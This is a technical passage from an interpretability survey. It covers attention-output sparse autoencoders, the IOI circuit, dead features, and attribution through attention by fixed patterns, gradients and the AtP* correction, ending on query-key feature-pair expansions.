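Kissane and colleagues broke down the attention output of layer 5 at the second "John" into features and an error term, then zeroed the features one at a time. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the logit difference between the names by more than 0.2 on average when zeroed. Zeroing the error term had little effect by comparison, so the dictionary had captured the parts of the output that mattered for the logit difference. The same three features stood out when Kissane and colleagues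 removed features only from the input to the S-inhibition heads' values, the route the 2022 circuit would predict.

All three features are active on repeated tokens, but they differ in where the token first appeared. Two are active if it came before "and", as with "John" in "John and Mary", and the third is active if it came after "and", as in "Mary and John". Similar features appeared in layers 3 and 6. Ge and colleagues, working on their own dictionaries at the same time, also found features related to "and" in this task.

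This suggested that only the side of "and" matters. To test the idea, Kissane and colleagues altered the prompts in three ways at once, while leaving the order around "and" intact:

1. They replaced the names with random other names.
2. They added filler text at the start, which changed every absolute position.
3. They added filler text between the two mentions of the repeated name, which changed the distance.

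They ran the model on these altered prompts, took the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name, and inserted them into runs on the original prompts. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, relative to setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", the model kept just 43%. This change should have made little difference if the signal had encoded only the order of the names.

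The tests don't depend on the SAE, so they are stronger evidence than an interpretation of the features alone. They don't fully establish how specific the signal is to the word "and". With other replacement words, the share of the logit difference that remained ranged from 29% for "including" to 68% for "plus", and the related feature in layer 3 also responds to "or". The signal may therefore concern conjunctions more broadly and be strongest for "and".

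### Where the reconstructions broke down

The "and" features occupy the middle of the IOI circuit. To describe the rest of the circuit in terms of features, Kissane and colleagues needed the SAE at every layer involved to preserve the model's performance on the task. They spliced in one layer's SAE at a time and measured both the logit difference between the two names and the overall change in the model's predictions.

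In layers 1 to 6, the logit difference stayed close to normal. In layers 0, 7 and 8, it dropped noticeably. In the last three layers it rose, but the predictions as a whole changed so much that the SAEs were probably breaking something. They may have lacked features for the negative name movers, which normally lower the correct name's logit.

Splicing in several layers together gave the same result. The dictionaries were good enough for the layers with the previous-token heads and the induction heads, but not for those with the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Kissane and colleagues therefore could not build an end-to-end feature circuit for IOI.

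The general results in the table did not predict which dictionaries would work on IOI. The layer 0 dictionary had the best figures, recovering 99% of the loss with only 3 active features, but it failed, while the layer 1 dictionary recovered 78% and passed. An average over ordinary text mostly reflects what is common there, and a circuit may depend on information that matters in very few sentences. Researchers therefore have to test a dictionary on the particular task they want to use it for.

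It is unclear why the late layers did worse. Kissane and colleagues suggested that the middle layers use general features, such as "this token is a repeat", whereas the late layers need a separate feature for each name. Such features would be numerous and rarely active, so training would include few examples of each. If so, larger dictionaries should help, but only if training puts the extra features to use, and on attention outputs it often doesn't.

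### Dead features and the low dimension of attention outputs

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that SAEs on attention outputs had far more dead features than SAEs on the residual stream. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active over 10 million tokens. They argued that this probably happens because attention outputs fill much less of their available space.

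To measure this they used the *effective rank*. The singular values $\sigma_k$ of a large set of activations describe how widely the activations spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their total gives shares $p_k$, and

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big) .$$

Effective rank measures how many directions activations spread across and how evenly. Activations that spread equally along 100 directions and not at all along any others have an effective rank of 100, and a less even spread along those directions gives a lower number. Across several model families, attention outputs had an effective rank of around 60% of the full dimension, against roughly 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of GPT-2 small, it was 515 of 768 for attention outputs and 703 for MLP outputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, recovering over 99% of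 the loss took 39% of the dimensions for attention outputs and 97% for the residual stream.

The dead features followed the same division. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, with dictionaries of 32,768 features and an L0 of 64:

| Layer | Attention output: effective rank | Attention output: dead features | Residual stream: effective rank | Residual stream: dead features |
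|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 76% | 3,664 | 0.06% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 55% | 3,611 | 8% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 57% | 3,634 | 0.09% |

Larger dictionaries had a higher share of dead features. In a layer 7 dictionary twice this size, 94% of the features were dead at an L0 of 32.

The proposed explanation for the dead features is that SAE training normally starts from random directions. If the data occupy only part of the space, many of these directions point largely outside that part, and their features never become active enough to be trained. Wang, Ge and colleagues therefore projected the initial directions onto the part of the space where the activations vary most. In layer 15, with an L0 of 50, this reduced the number of dead features from about 16,000 to 4. With a million features, the new starting point was not enough by itself, but combining it with an optimiser that only updates features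 with a nonzero gradient reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%.

This intervention makes the explanation more credible than a correlation would, though Wang, Ge and colleagues still regarded the causal mechanism as unresolved. The new method also didn't reduce dead features equally well in every layer. In layer 7 it left more than 5,000, while an older method that added a penalty to the training loss left 98. Live features aren't necessarily useful, however, since the new method still had the lower reconstruction error in that layer.

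The 2026 conference version of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* attributes the low dimension to overlap between the heads. The twelve heads in each layer of GPT-2 small have 64 dimensions each, so they could fill the 768 dimensions of the residual stream only if no two wrote in the same directions. Heads that share behaviours would be expected to overlap in this way, but heads could also write in the same directions for unrelated purposes.

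It is uncertain how much of this applies to the 2024 dictionaries. Wang, Ge and colleagues trained their SAEs on the layer's final output, and found that $W_O$ itself compresses the heads' results into fewer effective dimensions. Kissane and colleagues had trained on the vectors before $W_O$. Both places may in principle contain the same features, but SAEs may not learn them equally easily from both.

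Reducing the number of dead features would not necessarily have rescued the IOI circuit either. Reviving almost all of them in layer 15 lowered the normalised reconstruction error only from 0.334 to 0.317, so most of the error had some other source.

### Attention features in attribution graphs

By 2025, Anthropic's team could add attention features to its attribution graphs, which trace the active features on a single prompt. The graphs relied on cross-layer transcoders, sparse networks that stand in for the MLP layers and can write to several later layers. A single edge between two features at different positions summed every path through the attention heads between them. Jermyn and colleagues added attention output SAEs so that these paths would pass through visible features, which showed the layer and position at which attention had acted.

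The graphs became somewhat easier to interpret, but less so than the team had expected. Many of the new features resembled ones already in the graphs or were easy to guess from them. This is only a mild criticism of the features, which Jermyn and colleagues also found broadly interpretable, including some for induction and succession. The result suggests that the difficulty of interpreting these graphs seldom came from missing information about what heads write.

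Attention output SAEs could not explain why a head attends where it does. Their input is the heads' output, computed after the attention pattern has weighted the values, and different patterns can produce the same output. For example, a head that splits its attention equally between values of 2 and 4 outputs 3, as does a head that attends only to a value of 3. Jermyn and colleagues noted that the features don't help explain how patterns form. Kissane and colleagues had listed the QK circuits among the parts of the transformer their work left unexplained, although they did use their features to analyse the attention scores of one name-mover head.

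## Attributing through attention with a fixed pattern or with gradients, 2024

Attention output SAEs gave researchers nodes for a feature graph that runs through attention, but they still had to assign a value to each edge. In 2024, some held the attention pattern fixed and counted only what a head copied from each position. Others took gradients through the whole layer, including the softmax. The two approaches give the same results for what the head copied, but features that determine where the head attends get no edge under the first approach and an unreliable one under the second.

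### The contribution of one source position

Take a feature in a later layer with encoder vector $e$. Apart from a constant, its activation before the ReLU is the dot product of $e$ with the residual stream at its own position $i$. The share that comes from one head is

$$e \cdot h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\big(W_{OV}^\top e\big)\cdot x_j .$$

Each term belongs to one source position $j$ and equals the pattern weight times a fixed linear map of the residual stream there. The vector $W_{OV}^\top e$ is the direction to read from the stream at the source, just as $e$ is at the destination, and the head passes on the stream's component along it.

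Writing $x_j$ as a sum of dictionary features and an error term gives the contribution of a single earlier feature $u$, with activation $a_u$ and decoder direction $d_u$:

$$A_{ij} \times a_u \times \big(e^\top W_{OV}\, d_u\big) .$$

Only the last factor is the same on every prompt. In the earlier example of a head with two source positions, the left position contributed 0.88 × 3. If two features supplied 2.5 and 0.5 of that 3, they would contribute 0.88 × 2.5 = 2.20 and 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44.

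Such methods also hold the layer normalisation scaling factor fixed. Dunefsky and colleagues estimated it by comparing the vector's length before and after normalisation.

On a given prompt, the contributions sum exactly to the head's share. Someone assumes a fixed pattern when they read a contribution as an influence, meaning the amount by which the later feature would change if the earlier one were absent. Removing a feature can change the attention scores and therefore the whole pattern, which the sum above doesn't account for.

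Dunefsky and colleagues described holding attention patterns fixed as standard practice and traced it to the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues. They acknowledged that it hides how features contribute to composition through queries and keys, but argued that the OV circuit is extremely informative by itself.

### From attention features back to tokens

Direct feature attribution by source position is the simplest use of the formula. The SAEs of Kissane and colleagues read the heads' results $z_k$ before the matrix $W_O$, so value vectors take the place of the OV matrix. If $w_k$ is the slice of a feature's encoder vector that belongs to head $k$, and $v^k_j$ is that head's value at position $j$, the feature's activation before the ReLU (again without constants) is

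$$\sum_k w_k \cdot z_k = \sum_k \sum_j A^k_{ij}\,\big(w_k \cdot v^k_j\big) .$$

The terms for one position add up to its attribution.

One such split goes back only a single layer. Kissane and colleagues therefore extended it to *recursive direct feature attribution*, which repeats the split until it reaches the input tokens:

1. Choose an attention feature that is active at some destination position.
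2. With the patterns frozen, split its activation by source position and pick a position that contributed strongly.
3. Break the residual stream at that position into features, using SAEs trained on the stream, and compute how much each one contributed through the values.
4. Split each of these residual features by the components that wrote to the stream, which are the token and position embeddings, the earlier attention layers and the earlier MLP layers.
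5. Break the outputs of the earlier attention layers into attention features.
6. Take one of those features, treat the source position as the new destination, and start again.

They released a tool that does this for GPT-2 small on any prompt. On "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", they started from a layer 3 attention feature at "She" and traced its activation back to two residual features at the token "anda". One is for names ending in "anda", and the other is for "Amanda" and raises the probability of last names. In a trace from layer 10 on "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", information about "Dave" moved first to "is" and then to the end of the prompt.

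Both traces are readable, and the second would be hard to guess from the text. Neither explains why the head at "She" attended to "anda", or why anything at the end of the second prompt attended to "is". The recursion also follows only routes between attention layers, and stops wherever an MLP layer wrote the feature, because the MLP's activation function is nonlinear.

### Transcoder circuits through heads

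Transcoders removed that second obstacle. The method of Dunefsky and colleagues starts from one feature and computes the contributions to it from every earlier transcoder feature at the same position, every head at every available source position, and the token embedding. It keeps the few largest contributions and repeats the search from each. When a path goes through a head, the vector $A_{ij}W_{OV}^\top e$ replaces $e$ and the search continues at the source position. Pruning is necessary because the number of possible paths through heads grows quickly with depth.

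The best evidence that such paths are informative comes from a test in which the researchers picked a random feature from a layer 8 transcoder in GPT-2 small and, without seeing the text, tried to work out what it responds to from attributions and weights alone. To interpret a layer 0 feature without examples, they used its *de-embedding*, a list of how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate it directly.

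On the first prompt, the feature was active at position 37. Features for semicolons contributed from that same position. Through attention heads, position 36 contributed a feature for years such as 1973 and 1967, position 35 a feature for surnames, and position 31 a feature for an opening parenthesis. Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations, such as one separating two authors and their dates. A second prompt gave similar results, and when they looked at the feature's strongest examples, they found that the guess was right. They carried out nine of these blind studies, most under stricter rules that also forbade using layer 0 features active on the prompt.

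Dunefsky and colleagues also applied this method to a task that earlier researchers had studied in terms of heads and neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 37. The strongest paths ran through head 1 of layer 9 into features of the layer 10 transcoder, which matched the earlier work. Across all 100 prompts of this form, they took the layer 10 features whose activation varied most and traced them back through that head to layer 0 features for two-digit numbers. The layer 10 features were active on years in a certain range and raised the logits of later years.

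This result also held for the part of the edge that depends only on weights. Without the prompt, and therefore without the attention pattern, the strongest connections through the head still led to layer 0 features with two-digit numbers among their top tokens. There are only 100 such tokens in a vocabulary of more than 50,000, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. It means that the head's OV circuit is suited to carrying information about years whenever the head attends to one. The path doesn't explain why the head attends to the "37", which depends on its QK circuit. Dunefsky and colleagues listed the fixed pattern among the limitations of their method and suggested extending transcoders to approximate the attention softmax.

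### The same assumption in the Othello and GPT-2 graphs

A few months earlier, He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, had built feature circuits for a six-layer model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They trained dictionaries on the output of every component that writes to the residual stream and traced attention features back through the OV circuit. They treated the attention pattern as a constant because they considered its computation independent of the OV circuit. The two computations use separate weight matrices, but both read the same residual stream, so one feature at the source position can affect both what the head copies and how strongly it attends there.

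He and colleagues treated MLP layers similarly to attention. Common activation functions multiply a neuron's input by a gate that depends on the same input, so He and colleagues fixed the gate at its value on the prompt to make the rest of the computation linear. Ge and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, later used transcoders for the MLPs but kept the attention pattern fixed.

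Because Ge and colleagues' graph is linear, one forward pass and one backward pass give the attribution of every node. They pruned the graph during the backward pass, so that a node below the threshold passed nothing further back. On 20 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, this recovered more of the logit than pruning afterwards. They also proved that the attributions of all the leaves add up to the activation at the root. This lets a researcher check how much of an output a circuit accounts for without removing anything from the model, and therefore without triggering backup heads. However, the proof holds for the graph with its attention patterns already fixed, so a circuit can account for all of an activation and still contain none of the features that determined where the heads attended.

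In Ge and colleagues' induction example, "WebM" occurs twice in a sentence, and a feature active on the second "Web" predicts "M". With the pattern fixed, one "M" feature at the first occurrence supplied 35% of that feature's activation and seven others another 33%, mostly through head 1 of layer 5. All eight indicate that the token is an "M" or some other single capital letter. The head attended to that "M" rather than another token because "Web" came before it, but attribution with a fixed pattern doesn't show this, so Ge and colleagues had to analyse the attention score separately to find the features involved.

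The size of an edge can also depend on the attention pattern, which the graph doesn't explain. Another of their features is active inside square brackets, and they tested it on strings like "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". A feature for the opening bracket supplied 104% of its activation at the 1s, 103% at the 2 and 314% at the 3. (Percentages above 100 are possible because other contributions are negative, notably from closing brackets.) Nearer opening brackets contributed more than distant ones because the head's attention to an opening bracket was strong at first and weakened over the following tokens. In a graph with fixed patterns, this appears only as edges that shrink with distance.

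### Differentiating through the softmax

The alternative is to ask what would happen to the model's output if a feature changed, and to let the attention pattern change with it. The standard way to measure this is *activation patching*, which resembles path patching but replaces an activation everywhere and not only along one route. For a metric $m$, such as a difference in log probability, the effect of replacing an activation $a$ on a "clean" prompt ("The teacher") with its value from a second prompt ("The teachers") is

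$$m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a \leftarrow a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\big) .$$

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every activation. In AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

*Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together with two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient of the metric on the clean prompt:

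$$\nabla_a m\,\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \,\big(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}\big) .$$

The estimate is exact if the rest of the model is linear in $a$. If it isn't, averaging the gradient at several points between the two values helps. This is the method of *integrated gradients*, which Marks and colleagues used with $N = 10$ points for their sparse feature circuits:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\,\Big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}} \,\big(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}\big), \qquad \alpha = 0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N} .$$

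It takes more compute, and the amount rises with the depth of the model, because nodes that depend on each other need separate passes. If there is no second prompt, setting $a_{\text{patch}}$ to zero estimates the effect of removing the feature.

Dunefsky and colleagues noted that their fixed-pattern backward search computes the same numbers as multiplying each input by its gradient, with the attention pattern held constant. Fixed-pattern and gradient attribution therefore differ only in whether the backward pass goes through the softmax.

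For an edge from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$, Marks and colleagues multiplied two gradients:

$$\nabla_d m \;\cdot\; \nabla_u d \;\cdot\; \big(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}\big) .$$

This product estimates how much $u$ affects the metric through $d$. If $u$ is a feature in the residual stream and $d$ is a feature of the attention output in the same layer, the middle factor passes through the attention layer. A feature at the source position can act through the values and the keys, and one at the destination can act through the queries. Edges between the residual streams of successive layers need a correction, because part of the influence between those streams runs through attention and MLP nodes that have their own edges. Marks and colleagues subtracted those routes to avoid counting them twice.

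### The Pythia-70M circuits

Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. There were four sentence types, including some with a distracting clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" and not "do". To measure a circuit's *faithfulness*, they set everything outside it to its average value and computed

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

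where $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything averaged. Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's performance. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of it. The reverse test gave a similar contrast. Averaging out a few feature nodes was enough to eliminate the model's performance, whereas it took hundreds of neurons to do the same.

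The comparison somewhat favors the features, because the feature circuits could include error terms. One error node is a vector with as many dimensions as the residual stream, so it can hold much more than a neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this and also reported results without these nodes. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 on, because earlier nodes mostly respond to particular words, which differed between the sentences used to find the circuits and those used to test them.

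Marks and colleagues also put the gradient method to practical use. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They found its circuit, judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant to profession, and switched them off. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This supports the estimates for the nodes but is weaker evidence about the edges, because they chose which features to remove based on what each feature responds to.

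The edges are harder to interpret when they pass through attention. In the circuit for sentences with a relative clause, some features detect the subject's grammatical number ("athlete" is singular) and others detect the start of the clause. Attention then moves the subject's number information to the end of the clause, and Marks and colleagues describe the model as using the clause detectors for this step. A clause detector could help a head attend to the subject, or a head could copy the detector's own information forward. An edge from the detector to an attention feature doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because the gradient combines both effects in a single value.

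### Saturation and the AtP\* correction

To see how it combines them, let $g_j = e^\top W_{OV} x_j$ be what a later feature would receive if the head attended only to position $j$, and let $o = \sum_j A_{ij} g_j$ be what it does receive. Differentiating the softmax gives the effect of a small change in the inputs:

$$do = \sum_j A_{ij}\, dg_j \;+\; \sum_j A_{ij}\,\big(g_j - o\big)\, ds_{ij} .$$

The first sum is the fixed-pattern attribution applied to a small change. The second sum is the effect of changing where the head attends. Raising a position's score increases the later feature if attending to that position adds more to the feature than the current average, and decreases it if attending there adds less.

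The second sum fails when a head attends almost entirely to one position, a condition called *saturation*. The output $o$ is then nearly equal to $g_j$ for that position, so $g_j - o$ is close to zero there, and the pattern weight is close to zero at every other position. The whole sum is therefore close to zero, even if a feature in the query is the only reason the head attends where it does. The gradient measures only the effect of a small change to that feature, which is negligible here, and misses that removing the feature completely would change where the head attends.

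Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found that this happens in practice. They ranked the query, key, value and output vectors of every head in Pythia-12B by their true effect and by the attribution patching estimate, using one prompt about Barcelona and Spain and another about Beijing and China. Many vectors with a large true effect ranked low in the estimate, especially queries and keys. Many of these vectors changed the attention pattern a great deal when replaced, as saturation would predict.

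Their correction, part of a method called AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only from that point on. For a query, it combines the query from the second prompt with the keys from the clean prompt, calculates the resulting pattern weights $A'_{ij}$, and estimates the effect as

$$\sum_j \big(A'_{ij} - A_{ij}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial A_{ij}} .$$

Keys take more computation because one key affects the pattern at every later position. With a naive method, the computation for all keys grows with the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues reduced this to the square, the same as ordinary attention, and the full correction takes less computation than two extra forward passes. On the Barcelona prompt, it removed most of the misses among attention nodes.

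The gradient estimate can also miss a node when its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by only 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. This disturbs the cancellation but requires many more backward passes. Averaging over many prompts reduces the need for it, because such cancellations tend to be specific to one pair of prompts.

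These results concern the ranking of whole query and key vectors. Kramár and colleagues did not test how close the estimated effect sizes were to the true ones, and they left sparse features out of scope. One could apply the same correction to a single feature in the query, but this would require recomputing the attention pattern for each feature.

Marks and colleagues instead used integrated gradients to handle nonlinearity. They checked this method and plain attribution patching on SAE features and error terms. Plain attribution patching was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients gave considerably better estimates. But their formula for edges uses gradients on the clean prompt alone, so it can greatly underestimate the effect of an edge into a saturated head even when the estimate for the node is good.

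### One head under both methods

In the earlier example of a head with two source positions, the left position has a score of 2 and offers 3, the right has a score of 0 and offers 1, and the later feature receives 2.76. Suppose one feature at the destination, acting through the query, produces the left position's entire score and has no effect on the right one. Removing it makes both scores 0 and both weights 0.5, so the later feature receives 2, a true change of −0.76.

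With the pattern fixed, the estimated change is 0, because the head copies nothing from this feature. The gradient is 0.88 × (3 − 2.76), or 0.21 per unit of score, so removing 2 units gives an estimate of −0.42, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude.

If the feature produces a score of 8, the head is saturated. The left position has a weight of 0.9997, and removing the feature now changes the result by −1.00. The gradient estimate is about −0.005, almost 200 times too small. The feature has become more important, and its estimated importance has nearly disappeared. The other two methods can be worked out on the same head:

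| Effect of removing the query feature | Score of 2 | Score of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| True change | −0.76 | −1.00 |
| Fixed pattern | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | −0.42 | −0.005 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | −0.79 | −1.20 |
| Gradient with the AtP\* correction | −0.76 | −1.00 |

Integrated gradients overestimate the value in the last column because ten points are too few to sample the steep part of the curve accurately. The AtP\* correction is exact here only because nothing nonlinear comes after the attention pattern, whereas a full model always has later nonlinearities.

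A gradient that includes the softmax isn't always the better estimate, either. Suppose the score of 2 and the content of 3 both come from one feature at the *left* position, which acts through the key and the value. Removing it leaves two equal weights and contents of 0 and 1, so the later feature receives 0.5, a true change of −2.26. The fixed-pattern estimate is −2.64. The gradient adds −0.42 for the change in attention, giving −3.06, which is further off. It calculates the effect of losing the content using the original attention weights, and the effect of losing the attention using the original content.

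An edge computed with a fixed pattern measures how much content a head carried from one feature to another, given where it attended. Part of this amount depends only on weights and can be checked on other prompts. The edge leaves out effects on where the head attends. An edge computed from a full gradient adds those effects to the content in a single number, which holds only near the input on which it was measured. In the example, the effect of one unit of score is 0.50 when the score is 0, 0.21 when it is 2 and 0.0007 when it is 8.

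The difference matters most when an edge is missing. A feature that acts only through the query never gets an edge under a fixed pattern, however important it is. With gradients, a value near zero can mean that the feature has no influence on the head, or that its influence is so strong that the softmax has saturated. To tell these two cases apart, a researcher has to remove the feature and recompute the attention pattern.

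## Why query-key scores do not reduce to a linear feature circuit

Neither freezing the attention pattern nor differentiating through it reliably attributes effects to a feature that acts through a query or a key. Researchers can instead explain the attention score separately, as an exact sum over pairs of features, but each edge in an ordinary feature circuit joins one feature to one other and cannot represent a pair's joint contribution to the score.

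### Expanding the score

Suppose a dictionary rebuilds the residual stream that a head reads. At the destination $i$ and the source $j$,

$$x_i = b + \sum_u a_u d_u + \epsilon_i, \qquad x_j = b + \sum_v a'_v d_v + \epsilon_j,$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_v$ are the feature activations at the two positions, $b$ is the decoder's constant bias and $\epsilon$ is the error term. Substituting both into $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ and multiplying out gives

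$$s_{ij} = \sum_u \sum_v a_u\, a'_v \,\big(d_u^\top W_{QK}\, d_v\big) + B + E .$$

The bracket is the weight of the pair. It depends only on the model and the dictionary, so it is the same on every prompt. $B$ collects the terms in which the decoder bias takes the place of one or both features,

$$B = \sum_u a_u\, d_u^\top W_{QK}\, b + \sum_v a'_v\, b^\top W_{QK}\, d_v + b^\top W_{QK}\, b,$$

and $E$ collects everything that involves an error term,

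$$E = \epsilon_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + (x_i - \epsilon_i)^\top W_{QK}\, \epsilon_j .$$

He et al. wrote down the double sum for their Othello model in February 2024, and Ge et al. did so for GPT-2 small in May. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses dictionaries for the queries and keys themselves, so a pair's weight is just the dot product of two dictionary directions.

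The expansion is exact on a given prompt if the layer normalisation factors come from the forward pass. An analysis that uses only weights has no forward pass, so Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, normalised each feature's direction separately. In 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B, the average rank correlations between the normalised and unnormalised results ranged from 0.88 to 0.99 depending on the layer. Their approximation thus mostly preserved the order of the features, although it doesn't give the actual scores.

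### A product has no unique split

If a destination feature has activation 2, a source feature has activation 3, and their pair weight is 1, the score is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. Removing either feature alone reduces the score by 6, so the two effects add up to 12, twice the score.

This can't happen in a linear circuit. If the score were the sum of one function of the query feature and another of the key feature, then $s(2,3) - s(2,0) - s(0,3) + s(0,0)$ would be 0, but here it is 6. No pair of numbers on two separate edges can therefore reproduce the score as the activations vary.

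There are several ways to assign credit anyway:

| Method | Query feature | Key feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each feature alone | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Gradient times activation | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half-and-half split (Shapley) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Pairwise edge | 6, assigned to the pair | (same 6) | 6 |

The gradient with respect to the query feature is 3, the activation of the key feature, and multiplying it by the query feature's own activation of 2 gives 6. The same calculation for the key feature also gives 6, so multiplying gradients by activations counts every product twice. This double counting arises before the softmax, so softmax saturation does not cause it.

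Shapley values, which come from game theory, average what each feature adds over the possible orders of adding them. The first feature adds 0 and the second adds 6, so each gets 3. Integrated gradients starting from zero give the same answer. The total is now correct, but the split depends on the starting point. If the comparison prompt has activations of 1 and 1, the score rises from 1 to 6, and the Shapley values are 2 for the query feature and 3 for the key feature.

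A halving rule also appears in related work on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes "relevance" backwards from an output through the network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes a variant, AttnLRP, that gives each factor of a product half of the relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains that AttnLRP applies this rule twice, first between the pattern and the values and then between the queries and the keys. Another variant, CP-LRP, sends no relevance through the pattern, which amounts to freezing it.

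Halving also discards the information about which query feature interacts with which key feature. Let features $q_1$ and $q_2$ be active at the destination and $k_1$ and $k_2$ at the source, all with activation 1. One head has a weight of 6 for the pairs $(q_1, k_1)$ and $(q_2, k_2)$ and 0 for the others. A second head has a weight of 6 for $(q_1, k_2)$ and $(q_2, k_1)$ and 0 for the others. Both heads have a score of 12, and halving gives each feature a credit of 3 in both. But on a prompt where only $q_1$ and $k_1$ are active, the first head's score is 6 and the second head's is 0.

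Such parallel pairings occur in real models. Kamath and colleagues studied a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the last token interacted with a feature at the source for the token after "Mary", and a feature for names of aunts and uncles at the last token interacted with its counterpart at the source. The cross terms between these two pairings were weak.

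In a product, a strongly active feature can also have no effect. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a four-layer model into many simple pieces, each reading one direction and writing one direction. The scores are then sums over pairs of a query piece and a key piece. One query piece responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but usually affects the model's output only when a word like "it" or "there" comes before the verb. After "she" or "they" it is just as active but usually makes no difference. Bushnaq and colleagues attributed this to the two key pieces it pairs with, which respond to words like "it" and "there".

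Of the four methods in the table, only the pairwise edge gives a number that remains correct when either activation changes. It joins two features, at two positions, to a score. A researcher can draw this as an edge with two starting points, but the methods for ordinary graphs do not apply directly, because they follow one feature back to another and multiply the weights along the path.

### How many pairs there are

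Ge and colleagues trained dictionaries of 24,576 features, 32 times the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream. With one such dictionary on each side of a head, the number of possible pairs is

$$24{,}576^2 = 603{,}979{,}776,$$

or about 604 million per head and 87 billion for the model's 144 heads. Ge and colleagues' own expansion is larger still, because they described the stream as the sum of everything that earlier components had written, with a separate dictionary for each component. Eleven dictionaries feed a head in layer 5 (one for the embeddings, five for attention layers and five for MLPs). Before they pruned unused features, that made about 270,000 features on each side and 73 billion possible pairs.

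Most features are inactive on a given prompt, so the list is much shorter. If 20 features are active at each position, then each side has 22 parts, including the bias and the error, and their product has $22 \times 22 = 484$ terms, 400 of which are pairs of features. With the pattern fixed, the output-value (OV) circuit of the same head has only 22 terms for the same two positions.

The 484 terms explain one score for one pair of positions in one head. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 pairs in which the source is at or before the destination, or 2.4 million terms per head and about 350 million for all of GPT-2 small. Twenty active features is also a low estimate for the later layers. In Ge and colleagues' residual-stream dictionaries, L0 rose from 7 before the first attention layer to 60 before layer 5 and 115 before layer 10. Two positions with 115 active features each have more than 13,000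 feature pairs.

A computer can, when needed, work out any of a head's 604 million weights from about 3 million stored numbers. The weight of a pair is the dot product of $W_Q d_u$ and $W_K d_v$, so it is enough to store one query vector and one key vector per feature. In GPT-2 small, each of these vectors has 64 numbers.

The list is hard to read because thousands of directions in 64 dimensions can't all be at right angles, so almost every pair has some weight, including pairs that have nothing to do with the head's behaviour. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size, but a long tail of small terms can outweigh the largest ones. For example, 400 terms of 0.01 add up to more than a single term of 3. Experiments in 2024 began to measure whether a few pairs are enough in practice.

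### Competition between positions

A list of pairs explains a score, but the head's output depends on the pattern. The softmax turns scores into pattern weights, and adding the same number $c$ to every score leaves those weights unchanged, because every exponential in the numerator and denominator grows by the factor $e^c$, which cancels. The differences between scores therefore fully determine attention, as *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states in a theorem.

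Some terms in the expansion therefore have no effect. Many models add a bias vector $b_Q$ to every query and another, $b_K$, to every key. As *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) shows, the score then splits into four parts:

$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) \;+\; b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j) \;+\; (W_Q x_i)\cdot b_K \;+\; b_Q\cdot b_K .$$

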